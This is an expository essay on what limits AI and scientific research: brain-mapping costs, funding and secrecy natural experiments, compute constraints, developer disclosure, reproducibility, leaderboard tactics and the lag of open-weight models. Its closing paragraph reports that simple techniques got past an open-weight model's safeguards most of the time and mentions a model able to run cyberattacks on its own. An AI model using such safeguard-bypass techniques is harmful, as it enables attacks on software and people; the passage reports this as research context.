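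Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports 2023 estimates by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading would cost $7–21 billion. The imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, or roughly three hours for each of the brain's approximately 70 million neurons.

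*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reports that experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron in a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, which seems plausible for the methods of the time. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years. No realistic budget could pay for that, so a human connectome depends on automation.

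Automation has already brought costs down. Researchers spent an estimated $16,500 per neuron to map the first connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Recent projects on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, thanks to faster microscopes and AI that does more of the tracing. At that rate, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion, the low end of Wellcome's range for proofreading.

E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developer of brain-mapping tools, hopes to cut the total cost at least a hundredfold. Its method gives neurons different combinations of proteins that act as barcodes. If the software cannot tell whether two fragments belong to the same neuron, it can compare their barcodes, so a person doesn't have to check. E11 Bio also enlarges the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can photograph it. Once the tools are ready, it aims to map a mouse brain in five years for $100 million,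 according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Marblestone and Payne suggest in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the cost could soon be nearer $30 million.

These are forecasts by people who want the project to go ahead. E11 Bio is describing its own technology, and Marblestone runs Convergent Research, which helped set up E11 Bio. Marblestone and Payne also say that conventional proofreading would take hundreds of person-years, while Wellcome estimates about 100,000. If the lower figure is right, proofreading was never the main expense. On Wellcome's figures, imaging would still cost $200–300 million without any human proofreading, so reaching $30 million or even $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging.

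A finished connectome would show which neurons connect, but an emulation also requires data on how strongly they affect each other and how chemical signals change their behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* concludes that the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms. The clearest evidence is *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Any laptop can run a simple simulation of them, and researchers have had the wiring diagram since 1986, but they still lack much of the activity data they would need for a faithful emulation.

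### Testing the claim that only funding was missing

The claim is easiest to test when a project has a fixed goal, a cost estimate and a result that outsiders can check. The seL4 project had all three. Anyone can now download its code and proofs and run the checker without relying on the team's word. About 20 person-years of proof work was enough for a small kernel designed for verification.

The claim is still untested for larger systems. The Linux operating system had a few million lines of code when Klein gave his interview. At seL4's rate of labour per line, verifying 3 million lines would take 8,000 person-years, four times the labour that went into Cyc. The real figure could be much higher, because Linux wasn't designed for verification, or much lower with help from AI.

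Funders can test the claims about mouse connectomes without paying for a whole brain. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so E11 Bio's target of $100 million works out at about $200,000 per cubic millimetre. The organisation could map one cubic millimetre, and independent experts could count the errors in a sample of the neurons and record how long people spent correcting them. A small trial would cost more per cubic millimetre because of the equipment, but it would show whether the barcodes replace proofreaders. Researchers already have connectomes for worms and fruit flies, so they can use those to test the separate claim that a connectome would lead to a working emulation.

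Cyc is harder to test partly because Lenat's goal was so broad. It also had no equivalent of Isabelle or an independently corrected brain map to check its entries against. Software can generate a thousand possible proofs and keep the one that passes, but a person had to judge whether each new piece of common sense was true and in the right place, which made the labour harder to automate. Lenat died in 2023, but Cycorp still has the knowledge base and could let outside experts run Davis's tests under an NDA that allowed them to publish the results.

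## Experiments and natural experiments on funding and secrecy

Nobody can rerun Cyc with twice the staff or a public knowledge base to see what would have changed. Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment instead, in which an outside event, such as a new law, changes conditions for some people or projects but not for similar ones. They then compare the two groups, and the result is only as reliable as the assumption that both would otherwise have had similar outcomes.

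The most careful studies of this sort concern biology and wartime patents, because AI has offered few clean comparisons.

### Long and flexible grants

Most academic biologists in the United States depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which usually pays for a specified project for three to five years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, funds people instead of projects. It typically supports them for five years, renews most of them at least once and lets them drop an idea that isn't working. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether HHMI's approach produces more important science.

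They compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still had to win NIH grants. The HHMI group had better records from the start. To correct for this, they dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners who looked like HHMI appointees. A prize winner whose record implied a 50 percent chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10 percent chance. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

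By these estimates, appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1 percent. The difference took four or five years to appear, and many NIH grants would have come up for renewal by then.

The HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of risk-taking, because merely picking rising stars should not produce more failures. But people who publish 39 percent more papers will probably publish more bad ones too, even without taking more risks. The changes in subject are better evidence of risk-taking. After their appointment, HHMI scientists reused about 10 percent fewer of their old keywords than the comparison group did, and they worked on newer topics.

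The study's main weakness is that it cannot show what the same money would achieve with fewer conditions, because HHMI offers more money as well as more freedom. Per dollar of funding, HHMI scientists published no more papers than those on NIH grants. HHMI's judges may also be good at spotting people who are about to try something new. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and, like Azoulay and colleagues, doubts that the model would work beyond a small elite. When other economists offered American professors hypothetical grants of random size and length, longer grants made only the tenured professors more willing to take risks.

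Fast Grants, a programme that gave scientists money for COVID-19 research in 2020, provides weaker evidence on the same point. The economist Tyler Cowen, one of its founders, published excerpts from a survey of recipients on Marginal Revolution in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). Of those who answered, 64 percent said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32 percent said the grant sped it up by a few months. Asked about their funding in general, 78 percent said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing money however they liked.

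That last answer suggests that the conditions on money can limit research even when the amount does not. Applying for grants also takes time, and 57 percent of respondents said it took more than a quarter of theirs. But the survey has no comparison group. The funder surveyed its own grantees, many of whom had reason to dislike the usual grant system. Nobody checked whether the projects that supposedly needed a Fast Grant would have found money elsewhere.

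### Public computing and the cuts of 2025

AI has had two recent funding changes that could in principle support similar studies. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource began in January 2024 and gives American researchers access to computing, data and models from federal agencies and companies. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of its effect on AI research. Counting the projects it supported would not measure that effect, because without the pilot some teams would have found GPUs elsewhere and others would have done equally useful work that needed fewer. Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, as some grant studies do, would be much more informative.

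The other change was a large cut in federal funding. SciPinion's *Whose Money Would You Take?*, citing *Nature*, reports that the government terminated or froze more than 7,800 grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation in 2025, and that about 25,000 staff left federal research agencies. Officials chose many of the grants because they objected to the subject, not because the research was going badly, so these cuts are a fairer test of how funding affects research than the cut after the ALPAC report. However, the total covers all of science, and there is still no good measurement of how the cuts affected AI. Some of the work published in 2026 was funded before the cuts, so an early count of publications would probably understate the damage.

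### A tiny model on a controlled budget

AI researchers can run controlled experiments on compute by training the same model several times and changing only how much compute they use. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung introduced in October 2025, is a good subject because its results seemed to show that a clever design needs little compute. It has 7 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a small language model. Training it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, took about three days on four H100s, or 12 GPU-days.

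Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle. The same small network does every step, so a tiny model performs hundreds of layers' worth of computation. TRM solved 44.6 percent of the puzzles, more than several far larger language models at the time, though the leading ones have since easily overtaken it.

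Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (October 2026) measured how much of this depended on training. It compared TRM with VARC, an 18-million-parameter model that treats the puzzles as pictures. Both models can learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model practises on 400 training puzzles containing 1,302 example pairs. In test-time training, it practises on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve.

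Rotating, mirroring or recolouring a puzzle makes a new variant with almost no effort. TRM's usual pretraining shows the model 1,001 variants of each pair 100 times, for a total of about 130 million presentations. At test time, a puzzle with three pairs gets about 300,000 presentations on TRM's usual budget and about 15,000 on VARC's. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained both models with every combination of five pretraining budgets, one of which was zero, and four test-time budgets.

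| | TRM | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Best score without pretraining | 19.6% | 35.5% |
| Best score with pretraining | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| GPU-hours for test-time training on 400 puzzles, small budget | 10–14 | 12–18 |
| GPU-hours for test-time training on 400 puzzles, large budget | 149–153 | 191–198 |

TRM lost almost half its score without pretraining, while VARC lost about a ninth. The larger test-time budget helped both models in every comparison. TRM's median gain was 5.4 percentage points, or about 21 more puzzles. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extra training would cost roughly $280, or $13 per additional puzzle solved. Increasing pretraining from 40 million to 130 million presentations improved TRM in all eight comparisons but VARC in only four.

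The scores are not directly comparable with the published 44.6 percent, because the original TRM's main training also included the test puzzles' examples. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each combination only once, so the small differences may be chance, and they used only ARC-AGI-1. The large differences show that TRM's design does not remove the need for training, although the total cost is still tiny by industry standards.

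Finding out why such a model works takes much more compute than running it. According to the table, test-time training for all 40 combinations took roughly 3,700 GPU-hours. A university group with four GPUs would need more than five weeks for that, and over six months to run everything five times and average out chance differences. Limited compute can therefore keep researchers from understanding an approach that they can easily use.

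### DeepSeek and the export controls

Laboratories with plenty of money can usually buy the chips they want. The United States stopped Chinese laboratories from doing so in October 2022, when it banned sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, including the A100 and the H100. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. The H800 did the arithmetic for training about as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China too, a year after the first ban.

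The hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, a Chinese developer founded in 2023, and Liang Wenfeng ran both. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. Unlike the cloud executives who said that capital had replaced compute as the bottleneck, he described a shortage that more capital could not easily fix.

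Five months later DeepSeek released V3, a model about as good as the best open-weight models from American companies. According to its technical report, the main training took 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s. Meta had used about 31 million GPU-hours on H100s for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Some of the savings came from methods that suited the restricted chips:

- V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which cuts the arithmetic.
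- It does much of that arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process and move.
- The engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, and limited how many machines each piece of text could visit. This partly made up for the slow links.

DeepSeek's engineers were clearly replacing compute with skilled labour, but it is much harder to tell how much of the saving the export controls caused. The controls applied to every Chinese company at once, so there are no unaffected Chinese companies to compare, and American companies differ in many other ways. Developers elsewhere were already building models that use only some of their parameters at a time, because efficiency saves money everywhere. A fair test would also include the Chinese laboratories that faced the same shortage and produced nothing notable.

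The shortage was also less severe than "ban" suggests. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and the H800 was legal for a year. DeepSeek's widely repeated cost of $5.6 million for V3 covers only the main training, at an assumed rental price, and leaves out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments.

DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 gives some support to Liang's complaint. The company said that the model's general knowledge was still narrower than that of the leading closed models, blamed the smaller amount of compute used in training, and said it planned to fix this by using more. The same month, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip than the ones then allowed, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Researchers could eventually use changes like this to measure the effect of the controls,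 by checking whether Chinese developers speed up when chips become easier to get. But the rules have changed so often, and companies have stockpiled so many chips in advance, that it will be difficult to match a change in progress to a change in policy.

### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

The closest thing to a large experiment on secrecy began in July 1940, when Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep their inventions secret. An inventor who received an order could not publish the invention, sell it to the public or get a patent. From 1941, disobeying risked two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, for about one in 25 patent applications. The orders covered many technologies, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office lifted nearly all of them at once in November 1945.

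*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) used that sudden end to measure how secrecy affected later inventions. Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, and secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical ones, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading. Gross therefore compared secret inventions from early in the war, which stayed hidden for years, with those from 1945, which stayed hidden for months. He measured each group against open patents from the same field and year.

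Among firms without a government research contract, a secret patent filed in 1945 was nearly 15 percent more likely to receive any later citation than one filed in 1940. Inventions that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern. Secrecy also did not reduce firms' citations to their own patents, presumably because they already knew about those inventions. The gap was largest in citations from patents filed three to four years later and then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of inventions building on the secret ideas never appeared, although the ideas themselves were not forgotten.

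The larger the share of a firm's applications in a field that were declared secret, the more likely the firm was to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government contracts reacted most. Some firms may have kept inventing in the field without applying for patents, but Gross thinks it more likely that they changed direction, because large firms could have done without patents more easily than small ones.

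The policy did achieve its purpose. Gross traced technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and found that they did not spread through other patents and books until 1945. A defender of the orders could reasonably argue that keeping radar from the enemy justified losing some inventions.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes officials applied the same standard throughout the war. If they became stricter and later chose only the best inventions, the patents from 1945 would attract more citations anyway. Gross found little sign of this. The Patent Office did not print citations until 1947, so he also repeated the analysis using new words in patent titles instead of citations and got similar results.

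### Restricted genes and mice

Two studies from biology examine a milder restriction, in which outsiders know that something exists but must accept the owner's terms to use it. The company Celera published a draft human genome in 2001, while the public Human Genome Project was still working on its own. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. Companies had to pay, and needed a licence to sell anything they developed from it. These terms lapsed for each gene once the public project had also sequenced it, which happened by 2003 at the latest.

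The economist Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that Celera's terms, which covered 1,682 genes, reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. By 2009, these genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies or hospitals used 3 percent of Celera's genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. But the public project had targeted medically important genes early, so Celera's genes were probably less promising to begin with.

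Williams therefore also compared two groups of Celera's genes, the 1,047 that became public in 2002 and the 635 that became public in 2003. The number of earlier publications on a gene did not predict its group, so the groups were probably similar. Research on the second group picked up as soon as the restrictions ended, but knowledge of what those genes do lagged for years. The data are consistent with researchers losing a full year of progress for each extra year of restriction and never making it up.

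Her results do not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 and moved its target to 2003 after Celera arrived. If Celera entered the race because it hoped to sell data, that hope may have brought forward research on thousands of genes while delaying work on some of them.

The other study concerns mice genetically engineered for research. DuPont controlled the patents on two methods, Cre-lox and Onco, and academics who wanted mice made with them needed costly licences and had to report to the company every year. Agreements with the NIH in 1998 and 1999 replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). The study used mice made with other methods as the comparison group because access to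 them did not change. Most of these were "knock-out" mice, in which scientists have disabled a gene.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found in *Of Mice and Academics* that easier access to research mice brought in new researchers and more varied research. In their 2009 draft, citations to the papers that introduced the affected mice rose by about 30 percent relative to citations to papers that introduced other mice. Citations from scientists who had not cited a mouse before rose by 38 percent, while the 13 percent rise among previous users could have been due to chance.

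The study's weakness is that the agreements affected only 130 of the 2,171 mice in the sample, and only 28 of those 130 were Cre-lox mice, which showed the larger effect. Murray and colleagues also measured citations rather than discoveries, although biologists normally cite the original paper whenever they use a mouse.

### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference from the wartime secrecy orders is that AI methods leak. An inventor under an order in 1942 faced prison for disclosing the invention, and few of the secrets got out. AI researchers change employers often, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Rivals can also learn a lot from a finished product. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek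 published a comparable model, R1, along with its own method. Secrecy therefore probably delays each idea in AI by less than the wartime orders did, though the delay for classified work may be closer to theirs.

A short delay can still matter, because Williams found lasting effects from a single year, and AI methods go out of date much faster than facts about genes. If her result held for AI, four months of secrecy would mean the field loses about four months of follow-on work on that idea. This is a guess, because a company that keeps a method secret continues to build on it, and several rivals may be close to finding it themselves.

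Leaks also help some people more than others. Gross found that secrecy did not reduce follow-on work on government contractors' inventions, because contractors could get permission to share secrets with one another. The leading AI companies similarly learn each other's secrets by hiring each other's staff. A university group or a small company can seldom hire someone who knows the secret, so it has to wait until someone publishes the idea or successfully imitates it. The mouse study suggests that such newcomers are the most likely to take an idea in a new direction, so secrecy may reduce the variety of AI research even if it barely slows the leading companies.

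The evidence on how secrecy affected wartime inventors is a poor guide to AI companies. The wartime firms left their fields partly because the government stopped them from profiting from their inventions, whereas AI companies choose secrecy to profit. A law forcing AI companies to publish would be a closer parallel, and it might discourage spending on research. Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new mice after the agreements, but this is only weak evidence that such a law would be harmless, since many of the people who engineer research mice are academics who don't make a living from selling them.

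Openness also helps only people who can afford to use what they learn. A biologist with an ordinary laboratory could start using a newly available mouse at once. DeepSeek has described in detail how it trained V3, but the main training took about 116,000 GPU-days, or 80 years on four GPUs. A typical university group can therefore study the recipe and borrow parts of it, but can't repeat the whole training. TRM's code is also public, and two researchers in Liège could afford to retrain that model under 20 different budgets.

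## What developers publish and what others can reproduce

The companies that built most of the leading models publish too little for any outsider to do with them what the Liège researchers did with TRM, even with unlimited compute.

### Scoring disclosure

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what they make public, such as whether a company discloses the size of its model. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it.

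In the latest edition, two researchers independently scored each company, agreed on 89.4 percent of the indicators and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
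| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 happened because the team started asking companies to write their own reports, which the companies used to publish information that nobody outside the companies had seen.

The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made some of the others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent a year earlier to 30 percent, according to a summary by Stanford CRFM, which helps to run the index (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). For six companies that did not submit a report, the team searched public documents. Those six averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the seven that reported. Companies that cooperate may be more open anyway, but the missing reports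 probably lowered some scores. Mistral's score fell by 37 points in the year it stopped submitting a report.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the compute, energy and carbon emissions of its model's training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it submitted a report, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

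The 2025 results show large differences in what companies disclose:

| Information | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Compute used in the final training run | 2 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

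Nearly every company publishes exam scores, but none provides the information an outsider would need to rule out that the model had seen the questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most 3 of the 34 indicators on data, compute and other resources. The two companies that disclosed costs, IBM and Writer, build much cheaper models. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. If a leading developer published similar figures, outsiders could answer many of the questions about what limits research.

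The index counts companies' disclosures without verification, and it gives terms of use the same weight as a full description of the training data. A company can even earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids it to disclose something. DeepSeek scored only 32, although other laboratories have learned a great deal from its papers.

### From open papers to guarded methods

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the sources of its training data and the compute used to train it. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave none of these, citing the "competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It reported that OpenAI had predicted one measure of GPT-4's performance from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This result is relevant to the dispute over whether small experiments can replace large ones. But the report gave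 the compute for those runs only as a fraction of GPT-4's undisclosed total, so outsiders could not check the prediction or easily use it.

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish their work. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research To Give Google an Edge* (2025), said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

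A six-month embargo mainly delays other researchers, but some of the reported decisions would also mislead them. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that DeepMind held back work in which Google's models did worse, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If a company publishes only its favourable comparisons, readers will overrate its models even when every published number is correct. All these accounts come from one newspaper's anonymous sources, and a person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company did not block papers on security flaws.

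By 2026, even companies that let anyone download their models usually kept the training data to themselves. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium has released the weights, data and training code of its national model, but it does not need to stay ahead of competitors.

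### What the law makes developers publish

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report covering its intended uses, a summary of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

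The law lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require them to publish a model's size, training method or training compute.

The European Union asks for more of this information but directs most of it to officials. Companies that sign its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to document a model's architecture, size, training process, data sources, compute and energy use. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, and businesses that build on the model can request part of it. The code only encourages companies to publish it, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Developers of the most capable models also agree to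 publish summaries of their safety frameworks and safety reports when needed to assess or reduce serious risks, but they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Act separately requires a public summary of the training data, including the main websites the developer collected it from.

Neither set of rules would let a university group replicate a model, but they do more to help people judge safety claims, partly because SB 53 penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU code scored only slightly higher than the others. But they gathered most of their information in mid-2025, before either set of rules had had much time to work.

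### Rebuilding a result from the paper

In January 2020 a team led by Google researchers reported in *Nature* that its AI system had read mammograms with fewer false alarms and fewer missed cancers than radiologists. That October, *Nature* published a reply by Haibe-Kains and colleagues, *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020). They objected that the team had not released its code and had left out settings needed to retrain the system. They accepted that privacy can prevent researchers from sharing patients' scans, but did not think this excused the missing code.

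The Google team responded with an addendum that gave more detail on the training. The team said that most of the unreleased code depended on internal tools and would be of little use to anyone else. The critics had argued that outsiders could not check the result, even though the system might one day influence cancer treatment. They had not shown that the result was wrong.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, such as drugs. The paper, published in *Nature* in May 2024, described the method in detailed pseudocode, a step-by-step outline that a computer cannot run, but included neither working code nor the model's weights. Scientists could use the model only through a website that limited the number of predictions per day and excluded commercial use. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest. DeepMind promised to release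 the code within six months and did so in November, for non-commercial use only.

By then other groups had built their own versions. Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery released theirs by September, and a group at MIT followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies can also use freely. Another start-up, Ligo Biosciences, reported several apparent mistakes in the published pseudocode after trying to implement it. With working code, Ligo could have checked directly what DeepMind had done.

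OpenAI disclosed much less about its reasoning model o1 and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 followed 130 days later. The method in DeepSeek's paper is fairly simple. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the better ones. This raised an early version's score on an American mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 percent.

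DeepSeek's R1 matched the performance of OpenAI's o1, but only OpenAI knows how similar the methods are. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek did not release its training data or full training code either, so Hugging Face started a public project, Open-R1, to reconstruct them.

The first close imitations took about four months in both cases, even though AlphaFold 3's imitators had a detailed description of the method and o1's had almost nothing. Two cases are weak evidence, and DeepSeek may have been working on reasoning already. Still, much of the delay probably came from writing code, preparing data and training a model, which would have been necessary even if OpenAI had published its method.

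### Private tests behind public rankings

Outsiders who can't rebuild a model often rely on public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some developers test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

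Reporting only the highest score inflates results even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a company tested 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moved each measured score up or down by 10 points. The highest score would then be about 20 points too high on average. Readers who see only that score can't tell how many others the company discarded.

Private testing also helps a company tailor a model to the site's voters. In April 2025 a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had labelled experimental reached second place. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Many readers missed the difference between the two, despite the label.

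The site's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors, that they had published their policy on unreleased models, and that any developer could submit more of them. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the same rankings, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the operators did not deny the private testing. New votes on a released model should gradually correct a score that was too high by luck, but they would not remove an advantage gained by tailoring.

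### Studies that nobody can repeat

Researchers who study a closed model usually send their questions to the company's servers. The company can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters at any time, sometimes without telling anyone. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84 percent in March 2023 to 51 percent in June, about as good as guessing. The June version had largely stopped following the request to reason step by step, so the same prompt no longer tested the same thing, and the drop did not necessarily mean the model had become worse at mathematics.

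Withdrawing a model is worse, because others can no longer test it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a model for writing code. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that about a hundred papers had used it. OpenAI restored researchers' access only after they complained.

Once a model has changed or been withdrawn, a failed replication is hard to interpret, because the original researchers may have made a mistake or the new model may behave differently. Some companies offer dated versions that stay fixed, which solves the problem until the company retires them. Six of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Amazon and xAI, did not disclose how they number and retire versions. This matters less for DeepSeek and Meta, the only two of the six that publish their weights,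 because researchers can keep a copy. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to keep them available to outsiders. Researchers can protect themselves most easily by saving every answer they receive and repeating their main tests on an open-weight model.

### How long secrecy holds rivals back

If secrecy works, models from developers without access to the secrets should lag. A common estimate of this lag is the time since a closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight model.

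*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of benchmark scores to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. When the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, the first closed model to reach its score was 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the intervening 29 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

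Other measures give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and defending computer systems. Mozilla used METR's data on task length to estimate that closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as those open models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with private questions.

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
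|---|---|
| Benchmark index, best model, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Capabilities index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cyber skills (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that some open-weight models score higher on public tests than their real ability justifies, perhaps because developers trained them on the questions or on very similar ones. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. According to Raschka, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, which suggests that it matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, released 71 days earlier. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm that combines scores from a different set of tests, found that no open model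 matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

Even a perfect measure of the lag would not isolate the effect of secrecy. Open-weight developers often have less compute, so they would probably trail for a while even if closed developers published all their methods. But they can also shorten the lag by training on a closed model's answers, without learning how the company built the model. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, attributes DeepSeek's speed with R1 to a quick switch to reasoning models, and Moonshot's success with Kimi K3 to using well-known methods at a larger scale. Secrecy may have mattered much less in Moonshot's case because the general approach was already public.

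The measured lag also starts at a model's release, when the company may already have had the model or method for months. If a laboratory discovers a method in January and releases a model in July, and a rival matches it in October, the measured lag is three months but the laboratory was nine months ahead. The comparison leaves out closed rivals too, some of which may have caught up sooner. The figures therefore suggest that secrecy seldom keeps the leading open-weight developers behind for more than a year after a release, but they do not show how much shorter the lag would be if everyone published.

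### What the delay costs and what it is worth

While a method stays secret, other laboratories pay to rediscover it. At least three groups rebuilt AlphaFold 3 within about six months, using money and researcher time they could have spent on something new. The rebuilding was partly useful because it exposed apparent mistakes in the pseudocode and gave companies a version they could use. But DeepMind could have provided both benefits much more cheaply by releasing the code under an open licence.

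Duplication is particularly wasteful when the method doesn't work, because companies rarely announce failures. If five laboratories each spend $10 million to learn that an idea fails, a published note from the first could save the other four up to $40 million in total. The field can also lose work that would have built on the hidden idea, as happened under the wartime secrecy orders.

The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a delay can give people time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) makes this case for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later,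 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

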